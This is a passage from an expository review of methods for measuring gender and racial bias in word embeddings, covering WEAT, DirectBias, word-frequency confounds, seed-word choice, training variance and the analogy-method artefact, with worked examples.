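where |N| is the number of words on the list. Taking absolute values stops female-leaning and male-leaning words from cancelling out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Suppose four job titles have cosines of 0.30, −0.10, 0.02 and 0. With c = 1, DirectBias is their average size, 0.105. With c = 0, any overlap at all counts as 1, so the score is 3/4. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest the strict version for uses like college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. But hardly any cosine in a real embedding is exactly zero, so c = 0 would give nearly 1 for almost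 any list.

For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component, but the number is hard to judge without a baseline. The cosine between two random vectors in a 300-dimensional space has an average absolute value of about 0.046, so the average occupation is somewhat less than twice as gendered as a random vector. An average can also hide a few words with very strong gender associations, so the projections of individual words are more informative than the average.

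DirectBias also misses associations between two supposedly neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. To measure how much of a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed each vector's component along g, rescaled the remainder to length 1, and checked how far the cosine fell. The cosine between "receptionist" and "softball" fell by 67 percent.

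One direction can't represent everything about a gender stereotype. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives the example of "math" and "delicate", which could have the same projection onto that direction even though "math" is close to "scientific" and "delicate" is close to "caring".

### The Implicit Association Test

WEAT copies the design of a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can. In one round they give the same response to flowers and pleasant words, and in another to flowers and unpleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists interpret the difference as a sign that people associate flowers with pleasantness. They have used the same procedure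 with names and faces to study attitudes to race and gender.

Psychologists dispute how much an IAT score reveals about an individual. The same person can get quite different scores on two occasions, and studies disagree on whether the scores predict how people treat each other. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), which introduced WEAT, mentions a laboratory study in which IAT scores did not predict how well people cooperated. Averages over thousands of people are more stable because individual errors partly cancel out, and WEAT loosely resembles these averages. If a WEAT result matches an IAT result, it shows that the same pattern appears in text and in response times, but not whether either test measures prejudice.

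### WEAT step by step

In the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replaced the response times of the Implicit Association Test with cosine similarities between word vectors. WEAT needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the test of flowers and insects, X contains names of flowers, Y contains names of insects, A contains pleasant words, and B contains unpleasant words.

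The first step is to give each target word w an association score:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

Suppose "tulip" has cosines of 0.40 and 0.30 with "love" and "peace", and 0.20 and 0.10 with "filth" and "poison". Its score is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. Suppose also that the same calculation for three other words gives these (invented) scores:

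| Target word | Set | Association score |
|---|---|---|
| tulip | X (flowers) | 0.20 |
| daisy | X (flowers) | 0.10 |
| moth | Y (insects) | −0.05 |
| flea | Y (insects) | −0.15 |

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y, which is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50.

A permutation test then checks how often arbitrary groupings of the same words would produce such a difference. Four words can be split into a first and a second pair in six ways, which give test statistics of 0.50, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.50. The p-value is the proportion of splits whose statistic is greater than the observed one. Here no split exceeds the observed 0.50, so p = 0. Many statisticians would also count the observed split, which gives p = 1/6, or about 0.17. Counted that way, four words can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however clearly the pairs differ. Two groups of eight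 words allow 12,870 splits, and two groups of 25 allow more than 100 trillion.

The last step is the effect size:

effect size = (average score in X − average score in Y) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

The averages are 0.15 and −0.10, so the gap is 0.25. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.135, and the effect size is 1.86. (This uses the population standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by the number of words, n. Software that divides by n − 1 would give 1.61, so results from different programs may not match exactly.)

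The effect size can't exceed 2. If all the flowers had one score and all the insects another, every score would differ from the overall average by half the gap between those two scores. The standard deviation would then be half the gap, and the effect size would be 2. Any variation within the sets makes the standard deviation larger, and therefore the effect size smaller.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues first tried WEAT on unobjectionable associations. They took their word lists from the original IAT study, with 25 words in each set, and used the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 and a p-value below 10⁻⁷. Musical instruments were closer than weapons to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.53. The 32 people in the IAT study had shown effect sizes of 1.35 and 1.66 for the same comparisons.

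The IAT's effect size depends on variation in people's response times, while WEAT's depends on variation between words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the two sets of numbers have entirely different meanings. The flower result therefore doesn't show that the preference for flowers is stronger in GloVe than in people. It does show that WEAT can detect a real association, but testing for false alarms would require a case where the correct result is known to be zero.

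### What the effect size and p-value leave out

If every score in the table were ten times smaller (0.02, 0.01, −0.005 and −0.015), the gap between the averages would shrink from 0.25 to 0.025 and the standard deviation from 0.135 to 0.0135, so the effect size would still be 1.86. The effect size therefore shows how consistently the two sets separate, not how strong the association is. When a program ranks documents by cosine, a gap of 0.25 might change the rankings while one of 0.025 might hardly affect them, so a WEAT result is much more useful when researchers also report the gap.

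The usual labels for effect sizes (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) don't transfer well to WEAT either. They come from Cohen's d, which normally divides the gap by the variation within each group. In the flower example that variation is 0.05, so Cohen's d would be 5, while WEAT gives 1.86.

Short word lists also produce sizeable effects by chance. Splitting N words at random into two equal sets gives effect sizes with a standard deviation of 2/√(N − 1). With eight words on each side, which is common in tests about gender, the standard deviation is 0.52, so a "medium" effect could easily arise by chance. With 25 on each side it is 0.29, so the effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects is far larger than chance would be expected to produce.

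The p-value is also a problem, because the test's "subjects" are words a researcher picked, not a random sample of people. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) treats p as another measure of how easily the two sets separate, rather than as a measure of statistical significance. A value of 0 means perfect separation in the direction of the stereotype, 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation in the opposite direction.

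A WEAT result near zero doesn't show that an embedding is unbiased. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that the test can confirm that a stereotype exists but "cannot prove the opposite". If a target set contains one word with a score of 0.30 and another with −0.30, the two scores average to zero even though both words have a strong association.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that WEAT averages each word's cosines into one score and treats that score as a single observation. The significance test therefore ignores the variation among the cosines and overstates how certain the result is. When they simulated data with no built-in bias, they could easily get results similar to the published ones.

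Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which works from the individual cosines and gives a range of plausible values for each word and for the whole list. They applied it to Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors and added two control lists, one of neutral words and one of ordinary words about people. The ranges were wide, and the differences between stereotyped words and ordinary words about people were not very large. The second control list helps because the name of any group may be closer to words about people than to words about furniture, for example. WEAT is partly protected from this problem because it subtracts one attribute set's average from the other's, which cancels out any closeness the two sets share. Measures without such a contrast lack this protection.

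### Word frequency

Word frequency affects cosines between trained vectors, because training leaves traces of a word's frequency in the direction of its vector. It does not affect cosines computed from a plain table of counts.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored the words in two public sets of embeddings by their closeness to eight female and eight male words. In GloVe 6B, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most frequent words leaned clearly male and the rest slightly female. Frequent words might really appear in more masculine contexts, so the group also shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia into random order. This keeps every word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so the correct gender score for every word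 is zero. Frequent words still leaned male in the skip-gram and GloVe embeddings trained on the shuffled text.

The likely cause is that male words are more common than female ones. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the copy of Wikipedia studied, and "she" 3.5 million times. If vectors of similarly frequent words point in similar directions, very common words will be closer to "he" than to "she" whatever they mean. A score based on PMI showed no clear trend with frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. But PMI is noisy for rare words and misses second-order associations.

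The same group then changed how often one word appeared without changing the kinds of contexts it appeared in. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, while "she" stayed above 3 million. They retrained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText on each version and scored more than 4,000 words.

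GloVe changed most. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned more female than "hostess", and "lioness" leaned male. In fastText every word eventually leaned female, while in skip-gram only frequent words shifted noticeably. The group found similar distortions for "african" against "european" and "rich" against "poor". In a separate test on shuffled text, cosines depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings the group tried, so changing the settings is unlikely to fix the problem.

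Cutting "he" from nearly 12 million occurrences to 10,000 is far more drastic than any imbalance between pronouns in ordinary text, so the most extreme reversals shouldn't worry someone comparing "he" and "she" in a normal corpus. WEAT is also partly protected because it subtracts one target set's associations from the other's, which cancels any shift that affects all target words equally. The distortion remains if the two target sets differ in frequency and the two attribute sets do too.

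Tests with names can easily meet both conditions. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on all the tweets, then continued training it separately on each area's tweets. They used a WEAT to compare how strongly the names of Black and white Americans were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. Areas with higher WEAT scores tended to have higher average IAT scores, with a correlation of 0.23. The relationship remained when the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population and region.

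Controlling for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets reduced the coefficient for IAT scores to 0.06, and none of the five measures of racial hostility or segregation kept a statistically significant link with WEAT. Positive words are more frequent than negative ones in English, and embeddings tend to group frequent words together. Black names are rare in areas where few Black people live, so they end up closer to negative words there, regardless of what people write about them. The raw correlations were already a warning, because areas with higher WEAT scores had *less* racial resentment in surveys and *less* residential segregation.

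Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains away all the correlations. This is convincing for the IAT but less so for segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency controlled, and only its statistical significance changed. Because the study concerns differences between regions, each represented by 500,000 tweets, it doesn't show that racial associations in the large public files are artefacts. Researchers should still compare names of similar frequency. For gender words, Valentini and colleagues recommend either matching the words by frequency or duplicating documents before training until the two sets are equally common.

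Frequency is one of several influences that give the vectors in a file a shared direction. As a result, unrelated words have positive cosines, and a few dominant directions can obscure differences in meaning. In the version of GloVe 6B with 100 numbers per word, the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors is 0.19. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this by rescaling the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran ten standard WEATs on seven models with and without the correction, and it changed whether the result was significant in more than 30 percent of the 70 cases. It raised some effect sizes and lowered others. Only two of the seven models were word2vec and GloVe, and the vectors in some of the others share a direction much more strongly (the average cosine in GPT-2 is 0.997), so the proportion for static embeddings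 could well be lower.

### Seed words

Both measures begin with lists of words, called seed words, that a person chose. For *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias studies. Others took them from psychology, dictionaries, census data, crowd workers or the text under study, and some gave no clear reason for their choice.

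Some word lists contain the stereotypes they are supposed to measure. One list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", so a test that uses it could make older people look "ugly" by definition. A list for domestic work includes "mom", which guarantees an association with women. The unpleasant words in the original WEAT include "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". If a corpus contains reports that a group has a high rate of poverty or cancer, the group will score as unpleasant even if no writer disparages it. The pleasant list includes "family", so a comparison of women and men on pleasantness could partly measure the stereotype that women belong at home.

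Antoniak and Mimno then tested how much the choice of list matters. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers of romance novels or of history books write more negatively about women, and measured how close six published "female" lists were to unpleasant words in each set of reviews. The two genres looked the same with some lists and very different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from. One list consists of stereotypically female occupations, such as "nanny" and "socialite", and another of words like "woman" and "she". The scores varied similarly in the Google News vectors.

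The pairing of words also affects projection. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, so that "she" might go with "son" and "daughter" with "he", a single dominant direction no longer emerged. This makes sense because the difference between "she" and "son" mixes gender with family relationships. But for a set of words about social class, the shuffled pairs produced a more dominant direction than the deliberate ones. A dominant direction therefore doesn't prove that a researcher has found the intended concept.

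Lists of names can fail to distinguish the groups they are meant to represent. Two lists of surnames, one meant to represent Black Americans and the other white Americans, both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", because these surnames are common in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far apart a measure places two lists, this pair scored 0.05, while a pair of lists of career and family words scored 0.93. Antoniak and Mimno also point to work by Ethayarajh and colleagues showing that someone could choose seed words to get the result they want.

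Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) independently rebuilt the experiments behind these findings for *[Re] Badder Seeds*, without access to the original code, and reproduced most of the results with small differences. Antoniak and Mimno had found that directions became less clear as two word lists became more alike. The new team confirmed this for Wikipedia and newspaper text but not for book reviews.

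Antoniak and Mimno consider seed words probably unavoidable. They ask researchers to trace where a seed list came from, publish it in full with a definition of the concept, and repeat each measurement with other lists, since a finding that appears with only one list is weak evidence.

### Random variation in training

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same corpus with the same settings produce different vectors. A downloaded file contains the result of only one of many possible runs, so the person using it doesn't see this variation.

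Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested how much words' gender scores depend on the random seed used in training. They trained 32 embeddings with each of two methods, skip-gram and GloVe, on each of three corpora, changing only the seed. They compared the scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores are identical across runs. Most words had a correlation above 0.6, which is acceptable by the usual standards. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correlation was below 0.5 for about one in 1,000 words in the whole vocabulary and about one in 10,000 common words.

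Their results on seed words are more reassuring than those of Antoniak and Mimno. Scores were mostly consistent across 23 gender pairs from earlier studies, and singular pairs such as boy–girl were more consistent than plural ones such as boys–girls. The eight words that stand for a concept in WEAT also mostly gave similar scores, with exceptions that depended on the corpus. Words for mathematics gave consistent scores in posts from a Reddit forum about science, but not in posts from one about history. The two studies are compatible, since pairs like "he" and "she" have a much clearer meaning than lists of surnames or of "ugly" words.

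Du and colleagues found a more serious disagreement between formulas. They compared three:

- the difference between a word's cosines with the male and the female word;
- the dot product of the word's vector with the difference between the male and female vectors, after scaling that difference to length 1;
- the number of male-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours minus the number of female-leaning ones, divided by 100.

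The three formulas had low agreement by the intraclass correlation, but the ordinary correlations between pairs of them were 0.84 to 0.92. This can happen when formulas put words in a similar order but spread their scores over different ranges. The choice of formula is therefore unlikely to change which of two occupations leans more female, but it may well change the size of the difference.

### Error bars for GloVe

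Running a training program 32 times is slow and doesn't directly measure how much evidence the corpus contains about a word. A surname that appears only a few dozen times has a vector based on very little data, but the published file lists 300 exact-looking numbers for it, just as it does for "she". *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) presents GloVe-V, a method for adding error bars to these numbers.

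GloVe-V holds the context vectors and constants from GloVe's training fixed at their final values. Finding the vector for one word then becomes an ordinary weighted regression, in which the logarithms of that word's counts are the data and the 300 numbers of its vector are the coefficients. Statisticians have a standard formula for the uncertainty of such coefficients:

Σᵢ = σᵢ² × [ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) cⱼcⱼᵀ ]⁻¹

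Σᵢ contains the variances and covariances of the numbers in word i's vector. σᵢ² is the average squared error left after fitting the word's counts, adjusted for the number of coefficients. The sum in brackets runs over every context word j that occurs near word i, with GloVe's weight f(Xᵢⱼ) and the context vector cⱼ. A word that often occurs near many different context words has a large sum and, because the sum is inverted, a small variance. To get an error bar for a cosine or a WEAT effect size, a researcher can draw many plausible versions of each vector from this distribution and recalculate the score each time.

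Vallebueno and colleagues applied the method to American texts from 1900 to 1999. The usual calculation ranked the words closest to "doctor", but the error bars were too wide to establish the order of the top three. They also compared three WEATs on gender: career versus family, mathematics versus arts, and science versus arts. The career test had the highest effect size, clearly above the mathematics test (p < 0.001), but its lead over the science test could have been noise (p = 0.11).

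GloVe-V also exposed a problem with dropping rare surnames, which researchers often do because the vectors for those names are unreliable. In these texts, Asian surnames were closer than white surnames to words for outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre", and the gap grew with the frequency of the surnames. The most frequent Asian surnames tend to belong to historical figures such as Mao, who are not typical of people with Asian surnames. Keeping only frequent names would therefore have exaggerated the association. GloVe-V lets researchers keep the rare names and accept a wider error bar. When Vallebueno and colleagues estimated the same association decade by decade, they found no significant trend, and they advise checking whether changes over time reported in earlier work are significant.

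GloVe-V covers only part of the uncertainty because it treats the corpus, the settings and the context vectors as fixed, so its error bars are probably too narrow. It works only for words that have more distinct context words than their vectors have dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 36 percent of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors, and 96 percent did with 50-dimensional ones. GloVe-V also needs the original table of co-occurrence counts, which the standard downloads don't include. It doesn't apply to word2vec or fastText, so someone who downloads the Google News vectors, which were made with word2vec, still has no comparable error bars.

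### Which findings survive

The gender lean of common words, especially job titles, is measured most reliably. Gender scores from plain PMI, which has no clear frequency problem, match the share of women in occupations about as well as scores from skip-gram and GloVe do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that gender scores for occupations in the GloVe and Google News vectors correlate at 0.88, although the two sets were trained with different methods on different text. Du and colleagues' results show that such scores rarely depend on a particular training run or pair of gender words.

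A gender score of zero may not mean that a word is neutral. If frequent words drift towards "he" for reasons unrelated to their meaning, a common word with a slight male lean may be neutral, and so may a rare word with a slight female lean. Comparing words of similar frequency avoids most of this problem.

Most published studies lack the error bars needed to rank rare words or to claim that one stereotype is stronger than another because its effect size is larger. Comparisons between regions or decades are even weaker, since the frequency of the names or group words may change along with the attitudes.

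Tests that represent ethnic groups by names are prone to nearly all of these problems, because the names are often rare, differ in frequency between groups and may not identify the group well. A large effect with a long list of names is still evidence that an embedding places the two sets of names differently, and a program that uses the vectors will inherit that difference whether it came from hostile writing or from the names' rarity. Researchers have to rule out the effect of frequency before they can attribute the difference to hostile writing.

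## Gender stereotypes in the public embeddings

Research on gender bias in the public embeddings began with job titles, the words whose gender lean researchers can measure most reliably. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News vectors and kept the 26,377 that had fewer than 20 characters, all of them lower-case. They then projected the occupations among these words onto the line from "he" to "she", leaving out titles such as "businesswoman", whose spelling reveals the gender. These were the most extreme:

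| End of the line | Occupations, most extreme first |
|---|---|
| "she" | homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer, guidance counselor |
| "he" | maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot, boss |

The list reflects both stereotypes and the way newspapers use words. It includes "warrior", which is hardly anyone's job, and "skipper" and "captain", which probably lean male partly because sports reporters so often use them for male athletes.

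To compare the projections with what people think, Bolukbasi and colleagues paid ten US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between the projections and the workers' judgments was 0.51, a moderate match on a measure that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The ranking of occupations in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages matched the Google News ranking much more closely, at 0.81, so the gender lean of job titles is not specific to one news collection or one algorithm.

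A second test matched human opinion more closely. Workers suggested words that are male or female by definition, such as "menswear", or by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". For each kind, the team kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender and checked whether each word's vector lay closer to "she" or to "he". The result matched the workers' choice for 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotypes. This test was easier than ranking occupations because people suggest clear examples.

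### The 150 generated analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues also wrote a program to find pairs of words that differ in the way "she" differs from "he". It gives each pair (x, y) the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

All the vectors have length 1, so the distance limit allows only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5. Without the limit, "her" would be the best partner for almost any word paired with "he", because "her" is so feminine. The program printed the 150 highest-scoring pairs, and ten workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

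At least five of the ten workers accepted 72 pairs as appropriate, including queen–king, convent–monastery and ovarian cancer–prostate cancer. The paper reports that at least five workers judged 29 pairs stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry, nurse–surgeon, cupcakes–pizzas and whore–coward. However, the full vote list in the appendix shows 29 pairs with six or more votes and another nine with exactly five. By the paper's threshold of five votes, the count should be 38, or 25 percent of the pairs instead of 19 percent.

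Neither percentage describes the whole vocabulary, because the program picked the 150 pairs that best fit a gender difference out of the almost 350 million that the 26,377 words form. The votes also depend on what the workers noticed. Only four objected to lovely–brilliant and two to hysterical–comical, although both pairs fit old ideas about women's intellect and temperament.

### "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker"

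The analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper is not among the 150 pairs. It could not have been, because "computer programmer" is only the 57,255th most frequent entry in the file, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out. It came from the standard analogy method, which takes three words and searches for a fourth. For "man is to b as woman is to d", the program chooses the word d with the highest value of

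cos(d, b) + cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man)

The usual software also excludes the three input words from the possible answers, though the formula does not show this. The rule suits the test questions Mikolov and colleagues designed the method for, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan", where all four words should differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix, but Nissim and colleagues suspected that many researchers didn't know about it.

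For questions about jobs, the rule decides the answer. Every word has a cosine of 1 with itself, which gives the input word a large head start, as these invented figures show:

| Candidate | Cosine with "computer programmer" | Cosine with "woman" | Cosine with "man" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer programmer | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| homemaker | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| engineer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

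"Computer programmer" wins easily, but the software discards it and returns "homemaker". Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow input words and repeated the best-known questions on the Google News vectors:

| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
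| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The program cannot answer "doctor" whatever the vectors contain, so its failure to do so is not a fair reason to call the vectors biased.

The answers given without the rule against repeating input words are not evidence of neutrality either. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule, accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 74 to 21 percent. The program often repeated an input word, answering that man is to king as woman is to king, even though the Google News vectors clearly distinguish kings from queens. The advantage of input words therefore hides real gender differences as well as imaginary ones.

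The formula is also a weak test of bias because it never compares "computer programmer" with a gender word. The score for "homemaker" depends only on its cosine similarities to "computer programmer", "woman" and "man", so it would be the same if programming leaned female, provided those three similarities didn't change. The answer shows that "homemaker" leans female and is somewhat close to another occupation, but not which way programming leans.

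Even the relationship that an analogy question is meant to test can be unclear. The top ten answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to" include "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife", whose patients are women. If "dog" replaces "woman", the answer is "veterinarian". The program may be matching doctors to patients rather than workers to jobs. People also tend to ask only the version that could produce a stereotype, and seldom the reverse, "woman is to doctor as man is to".

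Bolukbasi and colleagues' own formula leaves the questioner fewer choices, because it needs only "she" and "he" as input. But a word paired with itself always scores zero, so doctor–doctor could never appear among the 150 analogies. The results also depend on the settings. When Nissim and colleagues gave the formula "man", "woman" and "doctor" and varied the vocabulary size and the distance limit, the answer varied among "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "nurse midwife" and "woman".

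Despite these objections, the embeddings do contain the stereotype in the title, as simpler measurements show. "Homemaker" is the occupation furthest toward "she" on the line from "he" to "she", and Bolukbasi and colleagues report that "computer programmer" lies closer to "he". Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases and object only to using analogies to find them.

### Bias between words that do not mention gender

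A gender stereotype can also make two apparently neutral words more similar in the embedding, as with "receptionist" and "softball", a sport that American women often play. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. They projected the occupations onto the line from "football" to "softball" and calculated how much of each occupation's similarity to those words came from gender.

| Occupation | Closer to | Share of the similarity due to gender |
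|---|---|---|
| pitcher | softball | −1% |
| bookkeeper | softball | 20% |
| registered nurse | softball | 29% |
| waitress | softball | 35% |
| homemaker | softball | 38% |
| receptionist | softball | 67% |
| footballer | football | 2% |
| businessman | football | 31% |
| maestro | football | 42% |

Pitchers play softball, so removing gender leaves the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball" almost unchanged. Receptionists have no such connection with the sport. Because "receptionist" and "softball" are both gender-neutral words, the association between them would remain even if someone deleted every pronoun and gendered noun from the file. A résumé that mentions softball could therefore seem to suit one job better than another even if it contained no name or pronoun.

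Each percentage is the share of a similarity that comes from gender, so 67 percent of a weak similarity may matter less than 20 percent of a strong one. There is also no independent standard for how much of a similarity should come from gender. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean strongly male, but they would be close in any sensible embedding because mathematicians study geometry.

### Career, mathematics and science in GloVe

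Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used the WEAT to extend the evidence from job titles to whole areas of life. They tested GloVe with word lists from three Implicit Association Tests (IATs) on gender.

| Comparison | Effect size in GloVe | Effect size in people | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 | 38,797 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 1.06 | 0.82 | 28,108 |
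| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.24 | 1.47 | 83 |

All three GloVe results point in the same direction as the human ones, but the sizes in the two columns measure different things, so it is better to compare the GloVe results with chance. With eight words in each set, chance alone produces effect sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.52. The career result is three and a half times that figure and the mathematics result only about twice, so the evidence for the career stereotype is much stronger.

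The lists contain some odd choices that could affect such short tests. The career test represents men with eight first names, and one of them, "Bill", is also a word for a proposed law. The science list includes "Einstein" and the arts list includes "Shakespeare". Biographies of both men are full of male pronouns, though the effects on the two lists should partly cancel.

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) describes tests with the same target words but much larger sets of attribute words, drawn from the psychological dictionary LIWC. It reports no clear difference between male and female names in their closeness to positive and negative words. A stereotype that associates women with family and men with work doesn't require hostility to either, so a test based on positive and negative words could miss it.

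### What it means to match employment statistics

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also compared the GloVe vectors with the American labour market. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of women in each occupation, but many of its job titles have several words and GloVe has vectors only for single words. The team therefore reduced titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those that they couldn't shorten sensibly. For each of the 50 remaining occupations, they calculated

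score = (average cosine with 8 female words − average cosine with 8 male words) / (standard deviation of all 16 cosines)

The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. In a similar test on 50 first names that both women and men use, such as "Kelly" and "Jesse", the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

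These results are remarkable for vectors that come only from counts of neighbouring words. They show that the gender lean of job titles isn't just noise, but not that the leans are the right size. If women held 10, 50 and 90 percent of the posts in three jobs, and the jobs scored −1.2, −0.2 and 0.8, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the evenly split job leans male. Doubling every score would also leave the correlation at 1, so an embedding could exaggerate the differences between jobs and still correlate perfectly with the employment statistics.

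The 0.90 for employment figures and the 0.51 for crowd ratings aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that embeddings follow facts more closely than stereotypes. They come from different embeddings and different types of correlation, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' much longer list of occupations included colourful ones such as "magician". Ratings by ten people are also far noisier than a national survey. Stereotypes and employment figures overlap too, since people form many of their ideas about jobs by seeing who does them.

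A match with statistics doesn't justify using an association to judge a person. If 90 percent of nurses are women, you can't tell from that figure how well a particular man would care for patients. A program that favoured women for nursing posts on this basis would reward applicants for resembling the current workforce, which past discrimination and unequal encouragement helped shape. The match may also weaken as the workforce moves away from the 2015 figures.

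Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call associations that are true to the facts "veridical" and use "prejudice" for biases with harmful consequences. They argue that an algorithm cannot separate the two by itself, because the difference lies in the consequences and not in the numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that the link between programming and men might be a useful statistic in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because software might amplify the link.

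### The most frequent words

Most of these studies start from words that a researcher already suspects of gender bias. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, instead scored the whole vocabulary of two public embeddings, the GloVe and fastText vectors trained on Common Crawl. They used the same kind of score as for the 50 occupations and counted how many words were associated more with men than with women.

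In GloVe, 77 percent of the 1,000 most frequent words leaned male, as did 65 percent of the top 10,000 and 55 percent of the top 100,000. The larger groups include the smaller ones, so the drop is steeper when the groups are separated. About 64 percent of the words ranked 1,001 to 10,000 leaned male, as did about 54 percent of the next 90,000. FastText showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern. Caliskan and colleagues interpret this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English.

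That interpretation is doubtful, because the frequency distortion produces the same fall from frequent to rare words, as Valentini and colleagues showed for GloVe and skip-gram in experiments on shuffled text. A related study by Valentini and colleagues found that fastText also gives frequent words higher similarity to one another. Some of the 77 percent may be genuine, but we can't tell how much from the count alone.

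The greater frequency of male words probably causes the distortion, and it is itself a bias. Valentini and colleagues note that it can be measured by counting the words. The 77 percent figure mixes this bias in how often people write about men with stereotypes in what they write about them.

Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with each gender and grouped them by meaning. The male groups included technology companies, engineering, religion, sport and violence. The female groups included appearance and kitchens, but also slurs and sexual content. Word frequency can't easily explain these differences, since random text would not link kitchens to women and engineering to men. The insults and sexual terms associated with women also bear more directly on representational harm than gender associations in job titles do.

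In the same study, 62 percent of nearly 1,000 words connected with large technology companies leaned male, compared with 65 percent of the 10,000 most frequent words of all kinds. Without a comparison group of equally frequent words, the 62 percent doesn't show that technology words lean male more than words about other subjects.

*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* also compares the vectors with human ratings of about 20,000 words. Words that leaned male tended to have higher ratings for dominance (how much control they suggest) and arousal (how much activity), while words that leaned female had higher ratings for pleasantness. The pleasantness result is fairly convincing because positive words are relatively frequent, so the frequency distortion should push them towards men. Pleasant associations can still do harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that a link between women and "attractive"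 may disadvantage them if it weakens their association with words like "professional".

Adjectives and adverbs, such as "giving" and "emotionally", were more common among the words associated with women. At least in fastText, verbs, such as "fight" and "overpower", were more common among the words associated with men.

Testing an association separately among rare and common words is one way to address the frequency problem. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a proposed link between men and abstraction. The link appeared in 11 of 12 models among the least frequent fifth of words, and in nine among the most frequent fifth. A similar breakdown for the GloVe and fastText vocabularies would show which of their gender patterns hold among equally common words.

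### "People" and "men"

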